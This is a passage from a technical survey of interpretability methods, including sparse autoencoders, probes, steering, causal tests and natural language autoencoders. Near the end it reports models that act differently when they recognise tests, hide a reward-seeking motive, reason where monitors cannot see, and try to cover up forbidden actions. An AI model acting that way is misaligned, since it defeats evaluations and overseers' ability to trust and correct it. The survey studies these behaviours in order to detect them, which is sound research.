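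This is good evidence that the plane encodes the day, but weaker evidence about how the model does the addition. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work showing that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle for the computation.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether points between the days on the circle have meaning. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved the activation for Monday slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time.

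### Counting characters in a line

The most detailed study of a curved feature is Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to work out the current line's length in characters from tokens, which don't come with character counts. It then has to compare that length with the width of earlier lines and judge whether the next word will fit.

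The researchers used a dictionary of 10 million latents, trained with a method related to the SAE. Ten of the latents tracked the line's character count. One fired when the line was about 35 to 55 characters long, another at 45 to 65, and the ranges widened as the count grew. For most counts, two latents were active at once. The model's average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. The ten latents reproduced this curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

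A linear probe would have been misleading, because it predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which might suggest that the model stores the count along a single line. On a line, the vectors for 150 counts would have to be either very close together or vary hugely in length. A curve can keep them distinct at similar lengths.

Interventions confirmed that the model uses the six-dimensional space. Deleting it hurt the model's predictions much more when the next token was a line break than when it was not. Another intervention, on a line of 42 characters, replaced the average activation for a count of 42 with the average for another count, but only within those six dimensions. This changed whether the model predicted a line break.

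The geometric description also explained how the model detects the end of a line. The model stores the line width on a separate curve from the character count, and certain attention heads compare the two. An attention head scores a pair of tokens by transforming both activations and taking their dot product. The weights of these heads rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the score highest when the line is nearly full. If both numbers were stored along single directions, the score would be their product, which rises steadily instead of peaking near the end of the line. After finding one such head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that there would be others. They found several with different offsets, which together give a finer estimate of the space left.

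They say that the latents also described the computation accurately, but in many small pieces, and they call the extra effort of understanding this description a "complexity tax". Still, they needed the latents to find the curve. They first tried using only probes and interventions, which failed because they didn't know which quantities to look for. Even with latents, the curve is easy to miss. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports similar hill-shaped latents in open models and finds that automatic descriptions often miss their role in counting.

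### Where extra latents go

Tiling could also take latents away from other features. Michaud and colleagues modelled SAE training as dividing $N$ latents among features. An extra latent on a common curve can reduce the loss more than a latent for a new, rare feature, because it removes a small error from many inputs rather than a large error from a few. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ with $n$ latents. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so a larger SAE finds fewer features per latent. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents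 went to that manifold.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of real manifolds. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension, or four for a circle. This is probably because a latent's threshold is fixed. With a threshold of 0.9, a latent fires within 26 degrees of its direction at radius 1 but within 63 degrees at radius 2, so it cannot be limited to a narrow arc at every radius. The weekday and month circles in GPT-2 do vary in radius. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes covered the counting curve in much the same way, apart from some splitting by line width. Runaway tiling therefore seems unlikely for that curve, though Michaud and colleagues leave the general question open.

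SAEs can still represent manifolds badly even without using millions of latents on them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) say in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that an SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents can rebuild all of it, as the four latents do for a circle. They tested five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B with concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. None captured the manifolds compactly. The SAEs needed far more latents than a manifold had dimensions, and many of the latents overlapped. When the concept was years, some latents fired on years with the same final digit, while others tracked the decade.

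Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling helps explain why SAEs trained from different seeds disagree, since many sets of tiles cover the same curve equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic plane, whose directions changed from run to run, is a simple example. But Bhalla and colleagues did not measure how much of the disagreement comes from tiling.

Grouping the latents afterwards can recover some manifolds. In a small test with three latents for each of three concepts, Bhalla and colleagues found that cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used, failed to separate the concepts. Statistics on which latents tend to fire together, or tend not to, worked better. They regard grouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the pattern less clear.

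### Beliefs about a distribution

Besides facts about the text, such as days and character counts, a model has to represent its uncertainty about what comes next. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched the distribution, so the researchers could compare its activations with a known mean and standard deviation.

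With the standard deviation fixed at 100, activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along a curve. A probe trained to distinguish two neighbouring means worked progressively worse on pairs further along the curve, so no single direction represented "higher mean" across the whole range.

The curve also mattered for steering, or changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations. Sarfati and colleagues tried to raise the model's predicted mean from 300 to 500 by moving activations in a straight line towards those for 700. The predicted mean rose, but the predictions also became much more spread out. When they followed the curve instead, the spread stayed much closer to 100. They also could not reconstruct the activations for every combination of mean and standard deviation by adding a point on one curve to a point on another. This counts against treating the activations as a simple sum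 of separate features, even curved ones, though the evidence comes only from lists of numbers.

### Relations between features

A sum of feature vectors also cannot show how the features relate. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck sitting on a capybara. If a network represents this scene by adding a duck vector to a capybara vector, it gets the same sum for a capybara sitting on a duck.

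One solution is to transform each vector according to its role before adding them:

$$r = Ax + By$$

Here $x$ is the animal on top, $y$ is the one below, and $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices. Swapping the animals now changes $r$. But if the matrices are random, the directions $Av_{\text{duck}}$ and $Bv_{\text{duck}}$ will be nearly perpendicular, and an SAE will probably list them as two unrelated features. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. The number of features on the list is multiplied by the number of roles. The list omits $A$ and $B$, which would show that the two latents stand for the same animal.

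Echoes could also mislead someone trying to control a model. Suppose an attention layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token to the current one, so that toxic content appears along both $v$ and $Av$. A probe might detect toxicity well from $Av$ alone, while the model's next word depends mostly on $v$. Removing the probe's direction would then have little effect. Wattenberg and Viégas present this as a hypothesis. Transformers have the parts needed to build such representations, but how often they do is unknown.

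### Whether a circle is just two linear features

Someone who believes that features are directions can accept most of these results. A circle, like the Fourier features in modular addition, can be written as a sum of two directions. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a small flat subspace. Gurnee and colleagues say that their ten latents describe the character count completely, apart from reconstruction error, and that the attention heads' rotation can be described as a table of interactions between latents. Whether the count is a counterexample to the linear view therefore depends on the description one chooses.

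The definition of irreducible features doesn't determine whether a model uses one multidimensional feature or several single directions, because it concerns the statistics of the activations and not what later layers do with them. The steering results don't determine this either. They show that no single direction changes only the mean, but one can also describe the curved path as several directions whose strengths change along it.

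If two descriptions agree about every activation and every intervention, no experiment can distinguish them, and the shorter one is only easier to use. But a continuous circle of weekdays and a list of seven separate weekdays make different predictions about the space between the days. If the circle is continuous, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should mean something, some inputs should produce activations there, and moving an activation towards it should change the model's behaviour gradually.

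Gupta and colleagues tested these predictions, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They moved the activation for a weekday around the circle in equal increments at layer 2 and measured the effect on activations near the end of the network. These late activations changed in steps, little near each day and quickly in between. They also computed the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the late activations with respect to the early one. Its size was smallest at the seven days and along lines running outwards from them, like spokes. An earlier study had found smooth changes, but it had intervened close to the output, where few layers remain to turn a gradual change into a step.

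They then looked for inputs that might fill the gaps:

- **Time of day:** clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.
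- **Uncertainty:** with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", greater uncertainty moved the activation inwards along one day's spoke, not around the circle towards the other day.
- **Ordinary text:** in excerpts from web pages, the preceding words shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted that common shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

These results weaken the earlier suggestion that the circle represents continuous time, but they don't show that the weekdays are seven unrelated features. Seven directions in a plane overlap heavily, with a cosine similarity of about 0.62 between neighbours, and a plain list of latents would leave out the days' calendar order. The evidence from sensitivity is less certain than the rest, because part of the step pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names, and researchers don't fully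 understand why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others.

Weekdays also suit the discrete description unusually well, because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues suggest repeating the tests on concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, which has no natural number of separate values.

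## Language models: tests against labelled concepts, interventions and practical tasks

Researchers can also check features against concepts that people have chosen and labelled, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline made the front page. Nobody knows whether a language model's own features match these concepts, so the labels are only a substitute for a list of those features. Unlike a second SAE, though, the labels come from outside the method and don't share its biases.

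### What a probe shows

The usual test is a probe. Researchers run the model on labelled texts, record the activation $a$ that one layer produces for each, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from it. In logistic regression, the most common kind, the predicted probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the direction $w$ and the number $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for texts with the property and close to 0 for the rest. If the probe also works on new texts, the activation contains information about the property.

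A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. The first modular-addition network had a sixth frequency in its input weights, and a probe for that frequency would probably have worked, even though the rest of the network hardly used it.

The direction $w$ also need not be the one along which the model stores the property. Suppose a property of strength $x$ lies along $(1, 0)$ and an unrelated one of strength $y$ lies along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Reading along $(1, 0)$ gives $x + 0.6y$, while reading along $(0.8, -0.6)$ gives $0.8x$, which does not depend on $y$. A well-trained probe will therefore learn $(0.8, -0.6)$, although the property lies along $(1, 0)$.

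A probe can also respond to something that is only correlated with the label. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE latent that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUC of 0.82. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random text with the property above a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The latent fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

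### SAE latents against simple probes

That example comes from a test of whether SAE latents make probing easier. In theory they should, especially when data is scarce. An ordinary probe has to fit a weight for each of several thousand neurons, but if one latent already represents the concept, a probe built on that latent has almost nothing left to fit.

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether one sentence logically follows from another. They passed Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text through public SAEs with 16,000 to a million latents. For each dataset, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five kinds of classifier that did not use an SAE, including plain logistic regression and small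 neural networks.

Trying many SAEs and reporting only the best test score makes SAEs look better than they are. To avoid this, the researchers simulated a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and only then checks it on test data. They measured how much adding SAE probes to the available methods raised the practitioner's average test score.

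With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers also cut the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95%. In these harder conditions, SAE probes scored best in validation on up to 40 datasets but still did not improve average performance. In a third condition, the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels, and SAE probes were no better than logistic regression.

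They also trained probes on one kind of text and tested them on another, and SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUC dropped to 0.64 because the latent did not fire on the French phrase. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", fitted the English texts but was too broad.

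An earlier Anthropic report found that SAE probes had a small advantage. This may be partly because those probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, while the baseline combined tokens in a way that suits ordinary activations badly. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use the whole text in this way on 60 datasets, the probes beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. The figure dropped to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole text, through a learned weighting of its tokens.

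In another 2025 study, Gallifant and colleagues reported good results on safety-related datasets. They also combined tokens, used the whole dictionary and treated each latent as either on or off, but they compared their probes only with last-token baselines. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that the two sets of results need not conflict, because the studies used different representations, latents, classifiers and baselines. It warns against attributing the whole difference to how each study combined tokens.

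Newer SAE designs have not improved these results much. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that clearly outperformed its competitors on the sparse probing test in SAEBench, the standard benchmark, but improved only marginally on the baseline SAEs across the broader set of 113 datasets.

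These results are strong evidence against using current SAEs to build classifiers, but weaker evidence that their latents are the wrong features. An ordinary probe can use any direction, including those an SAE reconstructs poorly or not at all. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might help a probe only a little. In Chanin's synthetic tests, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features but matched the true directions only moderately well, which supports this caution.

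One latent was more accurate than its training labels. It fired on ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English, and often disagreed with the official labels. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and judged 25% of the labels wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. Using only one latent seems to have kept the classifier from learning the errors. But the researchers later found that they could also have found the bad labels with logistic regression.

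### Scores that random networks also earn

Many SAE papers use no labelled concepts and rely on automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a written description of a latent predicts when it fires. These papers treat a high score as evidence that the SAE has found meaningful features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a control for this test. They trained SAEs on untrained transformers with random weights, and the latents scored similarly to latents from trained models.

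A random network still produces different activations for different words and similar activations each time the same word appears. An SAE can therefore find a latent that fires on "river", and the description "the word river" will predict its firing very well. The regularity comes from the text, and the random weights preserve it. This is consistent with the results of Gerasimov and colleagues, who got readable but unstable latents from a random GPT-2.

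*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the opposite control, in which the language model is trained but core parts of the SAE keep their random starting values. These partly random SAEs did about as well as fully trained ones at detecting a concept with their single best latent, and they matched them on RAVEL, the fact-editing test.

The paper attributes the probing result to the size of the dictionary, because some of the tens of thousands of latents will line up with a concept by chance. This is plausible, since in a space of 100 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions to any given direction typically has a cosine similarity of nearly 0.4 with it. A latent pointing in that closest direction will respond somewhat to the concept, even though training did nothing to align the two.

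Both controls show that a high score on these tests is informative only when compared with the score of a random control, not that the latents of trained SAEs are meaningless. If an SAE scores 0.80 on a trained network and 0.78 on a random one, at most the 0.02 difference reflects anything the network learned.

### Changing a feature and watching the output

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to intervene on it. They can delete a direction from the activations, swap its value for the one from another input, or add more of it. Adding is the usual form of steering:

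$$a' = a + \alpha d$$

where $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers then check whether the output expresses the concept and still makes sense, because too large an $\alpha$ turns it into nonsense.

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, compares ways of steering Gemma 2 models towards given concepts and ways of detecting concepts. SAEs were not competitive at either task. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. One of the best detection methods was to subtract the average activation of texts without the concept from that of texts with it.

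Some of the poor steering results may come from choosing the wrong latents. Descriptions of latents usually cover what makes them fire, which reveals little about how they affect the output. A preliminary note by Goel, Kauvar and Turner in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) is titled "Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior".

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons both by what makes them fire and by what they contribute to the output. They steered open models by adding these neurons' output vectors to the residual stream. This worked about as well as trained methods but needed no training or labels. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

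Successful steering shows that a direction affects behaviour, but it doesn't identify the direction the model uses. Suppose later layers read a concept along $r$, and a researcher steers along $d$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with $r$. Doubling the steering strength $\alpha$ produces the same change along $r$ as steering along $r$ at the original strength. The mistake will appear only in side effects on whatever else the model reads along $d$, and a test that measures only the concept and the fluency of the text may miss these.

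### When any algorithm can be made to fit

A stricter causal test compares a network with a whole algorithm instead of a single feature. The researcher proposes an algorithm with named variables and a map $\varphi$ that translates activations into values of those variables. The map has to be reversible, so that changed values can be translated back. The test then has four steps:

1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and record both activations.
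2. Translate both with $\varphi$, and replace one variable of the base with its value from the source.
3. Translate the result back into an activation and let the network finish its run from there.
4. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

If the network and the algorithm agree for nearly all pairs of inputs, the researcher concludes that the network implements the algorithm. Most studies allow only linear maps, usually rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that without this limit, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network and any algorithm there is a map that aligns the two.

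The network that names red and blue eggs and cubes illustrates the problem. Its layer has a colour coordinate $c$ (+1 for red) and a shape coordinate $s$ (+1 for a cube). An algorithm with the variables "colour" and "shape" passes the test. A second algorithm uses shape and an invented variable, $q = c \times s$, which is +1 for red cubes and blue eggs and −1 for blue cubes and red eggs. If the base is a red cube and the source is a red egg, replacing the base's $q$ with the source's value, −1, while keeping the base's shape gives a blue cube. The map translates this back into the activation for a blue cube, and the network outputs "blue cube", which matches the output of the second algorithm.

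Every other pair works too, so the causal test can't distinguish colour from $q$. Allowing only linear maps can distinguish them, because $q$ is a product and no weighted sum of $c$ and $s$ equals it. Similarly, in Othello-GPT, edits through a nonlinear black-and-white probe worked even though "mine" and "yours" were the simpler variables.

The theorem also applies to networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with random weights on a task where the model must work out who received something, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". With a powerful enough map, they reached 100% agreement between the network and the algorithm. The map can learn which activations happen to make the random network output "Mary" and translate the algorithm's variables into those, so a perfect score can reflect computation done by the map rather than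 by the network.

A causal test therefore needs a preset limit on how complicated the map may be, and any such limit is an assumption about what features are like. A very tight limit may exclude features that the network uses, while a very loose one lets almost everything pass. Causal evidence can help to choose between candidate features only after researchers have decided which candidates to allow.

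Requiring an explanation to match a model's activations as well as its outputs doesn't remove the difficulty. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. Explanatory faithfulness is a better standard, since two algorithms can give the same outputs through different steps. But matching steps to activations requires a translation between them, and the theorem applies to that translation.

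### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Some researchers have responded by focusing less on whether features are correct and more on whether interpretability solves problems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on SAEs in March 2025. Probes built on SAE latents were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, particularly on kinds of data that were not in the training set. The team said it would make SAE research a lower priority.

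*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes a team's turn away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well. Three of the paper's eight authors had also worked on the study of 113 datasets. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a larger safety problem and have checkable results. Under this approach, a method is useful if it beats the alternatives on such a task, even if its features are not the variables the model computes with.

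The leading example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. According to the paper, the alignment tests had stopped working and interpretability partly fixed them.

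The repair required only one useful direction, not a catalogue of features. The 8% is hard to interpret, though, without knowing what else the vector changed. For example, if the vector also weakened the model's caution, the steering itself might have caused some of the misbehaviour. Steering with a random vector of the same size is one possible control, but it would not rule out a side effect specific to this direction.

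### Explanations in words

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do without a dictionary of directions altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one of the words in its prompt and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Both copies train to reduce

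$$\lVert a - \hat a(z) \rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the written explanation and $\hat a(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. This is the reconstruction error from the SAE objective, with a text in place of a list of latents.

Training from scratch produced gibberish, so the researchers first trained the verbalizer to summarize the text preceding each activation. Its explanations then accounted for 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded explanations that led to better reconstructions, raised this to 60 to 80%.

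The objective doesn't require the explanations to be true or readable. The two copies could have developed a private code that used word order or punctuation to carry information. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the explanations, paraphrased them or translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly less accurate, so the reconstructor seems to rely on what the words mean.

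However, the explanations contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved, so better reconstruction does not imply more accurate claims.

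Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the explanations describe something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the explanation mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two activations to the model's own activation. In about half the attempts, the model dropped "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Since the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", adding this difference may simply have made that word more likely.

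A second test avoids that problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a hidden instruction indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. It then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. This is better evidence that the explanation had captured a belief that influenced the choice, because the edit changed only the consequence of giving an even number.

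The researchers could confirm the most convincing practical result without looking inside the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned that language long before the model switched to it, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and found foreign prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with answers still in the original language.

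Other uses are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that a model had registered a possible test without mentioning it in its output. They read the explanations at 50 random tokens of each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to an evaluation. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent papers, this method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model's output never expressed suspicion. The method also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

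Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers changed the test conditions. For instance, making the scenarios more realistic lowered the model's measured awareness of being tested, as it should have. In its public summary of the work on *natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no direct way to check whether an explanation is accurate, so training uses reconstruction as a stand-in.

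Like SAEs, NLAs can therefore report information that an activation contains but the model never uses. Their explanations are also limited to what people can put into words, which makes them easy to read but may suit some variables badly, such as the six-dimensional curve Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters.

### Anthropic's new priorities

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in priorities similar to Google DeepMind's. The team's main goal had been to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how they work together. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also favours new ways of describing a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction.

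Lindsey's first reasons concern the models, not the theory of features. Developers currently monitor models largely by reading their written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time.

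### The case for a complete account

The argument against settling for useful tools starts from the premise that ruling out a problem is harder than finding one. An auditor can show that something is hidden in a model with one correct feature and a convincing intervention, but showing that nothing is hidden requires knowing that no relevant feature is missing from the list. If an explanation accounts for 70% of an activation's variance, something could go unnoticed in the unexplained 30%.

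A related limit of proxy tasks is that researchers can build them only for kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that Elhage and colleagues justified reverse engineering in 2021 partly by the hope of identifying new safety problems, perhaps even those of models that did not yet exist. A full account of a model's mechanism might reveal such problems, but a probe for a known kind of deception can't.

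Such an account is a long way off. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by *Media Monitor* (2026). Cammarata is much more hopeful. He argues that if neurons are already the right units, researchers can skip the search for a dictionary and set large numbers of AI agents to work on the network itself. Chris Potts of Stanford, quoted in the same report, considers this little more than a hunch.

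People must also be able to understand a complete account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption this requires the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms that let a network generalise. They present it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it.

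## Layer-by-layer gradients: where the analysis needs a list of features

Deleting or swapping features one at a time is slow when a dictionary has millions of entries. Gradients are faster, because one backward pass through a network estimates the effect of every small change to a layer. The backward pass uses only the network's weights and activations, so it doesn't require a list of features. But researchers usually want to know how much each feature contributed to an output, and for that they need a list from another source.

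### What a gradient at one layer is

The gradient at a layer has one number per neuron. Each number is how fast a chosen quantity, such as the score of a possible answer, rises as that neuron's activation increases. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes these numbers by starting at the output and working backwards.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, $x$ and $y$, with activation (3, 2). Two neurons in the next layer compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x+y)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2y)$, which gives 8 and 7, and the network's score is the first minus the second, or 1. The gradient at the later layer is therefore (1, −1). One more unit of $x$ would add 2 to the first of these neurons and 1 to the second, which raises the score by 1. One more unit of $y$ would add 1 and 2, which lowers it by 1. So the gradient at the earlier layer is also (1, −1). A deeper network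 repeats this step at every layer:

$$g_l = W_{l+1}^\top\, g_{l+1}$$

Here $W_{l+1}$ contains the weights between the two layers. The algorithm first zeroes the entries of $g_{l+1}$ for neurons whose ReLU output is zero.

In training, the chosen quantity is the loss. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model's backward pass starts with the gradient at the output scores. This gradient is the model's probability for each token, with 1 subtracted for the correct token. If the model gives the correct token "Paris" a probability of 10%, the gradient is −0.9 for "Paris" and a small positive number for each of the other tokens.

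### Dividing the gradient among features

In the example, multiplying each activation by its gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 1, which is the whole score. To find each feature's share, or attribution, we have to write the activation as a sum of directions $d_j$ with strengths $z_j$:

$$g \cdot a = \sum_j z_j\,(g \cdot d_j)$$

The result depends on the directions:

| Directions | Strengths | Contributions | Total |
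|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 2 | 3 and −2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 0) | 2 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |

In the first list, two strong features have opposing effects, while in the second, one feature produces the whole effect and the other has none. Both lists give the correct total, so we can't tell from the total which list is right.

Removing the features doesn't settle the question either. With the first list, removing the feature along (1, 0) leaves (0, 2), and the score falls by 3. With the second, removing the feature along (1, 1) leaves (1, 0), and the score stays at 1. Both results match the predictions, and every such test will confirm whichever list the researcher started with. A reason to prefer one list would have to come from other evidence, such as how the activation varies across other inputs or what other parts of the network read from it.

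A dictionary with more directions than neurons adds a further choice. If it contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), it can represent (3, 2) with strengths 3, 2 and 0, with strengths 1, 0 and 2, or with anything in between. The contributions are 3, −2 and 0 in the first case and 1, 0 and 0 in the second. The gradient does not determine which representation to use. Both use two of the three directions, but the strengths add up to 5 in the first case and 3 in the second. An SAE trained with a penalty on total strength would therefore favour the second, so the attribution depends on that penalty as well as on the SAE's directions.

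### Reading a weight update through features

The same problem arises when researchers ask what a network learned from a training example. The gradient for a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the activation coming into the layer and the backward signal at its output. Suppose the incoming activation is again (3, 2), and the loss would fall if the first output neuron rose and the second fell by the same amount. With a step size of $\eta$, training changes the weights by

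$$\Delta W = \eta \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \eta \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ -3 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the features are the neurons in both layers, the update changes four connections. If the later features are instead the sum and the difference of the two output neurons, the update changes only the two connections to the difference, because the changes to the sum cancel. If, in addition, the earlier features lie along (3, 2) and (2, −3), the update changes only one connection. Whether an update strengthens feature A's effect on feature B therefore depends on the choice of features in both layers.

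Researchers can avoid choosing a list of features by comparing whole weight gradients between inputs, as the empirical neural tangent kernel does. This comparison shows which inputs the network treats alike, but not which features changed.

In one early experiment on interpreting gradients, researchers used individual neurons as the features. They trained small three-layer language models, recorded how much each training example changed each weight, and then looked for words common in the examples that had changed a given neuron most. One neuron's weights moved sharply on texts containing "war", although its activations on "war" had not stood out. In cases where the model predicted "war" either before or after this neuron was deleted, the deletion changed the predicted word 56% of the time. It also changed many predictions of "film" and "road". The experiment could find only changes that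 lined up with neurons. Finding a feature spread over many neurons would have required a different set of directions.

Katz and colleagues used the model's vocabulary instead. They proved that the gradient for a prompt of $n$ tokens is a sum of at most $n$ products like the one above, so one can study $n$ pairs of vectors instead of a matrix with millions of entries. They translated these vectors into words by multiplying them by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into token scores. When they trained a model to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris", the update to the first matrix of an MLP layer stored a copy of the incoming activation, which they read as "team". The update to the second matrix pushed the layer's output towards "Paris".

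At the top of the network, the vocabulary is an exact choice of features, because the backward signal is a weighted sum of the tokens' vectors. Each token's coefficient is the probability the model gave it, with 1 subtracted for the correct token. Further down, many of the network's other weights have transformed the signal, so treating it as a sum of words is an interpretation.

### Theories of learning take their features from the data

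Some theories describe how individual features develop during training. They can do this because the theorist specifies the data and derives the features from it.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions. It receives an item, such as a canary, salmon, oak or rose, and learns to predict its properties, such as whether it can move, fly or swim. If each training step is small, what the network learns depends on the correlations between items and properties. Saxe and colleagues split the matrix of correlations into modes using the singular value decomposition:

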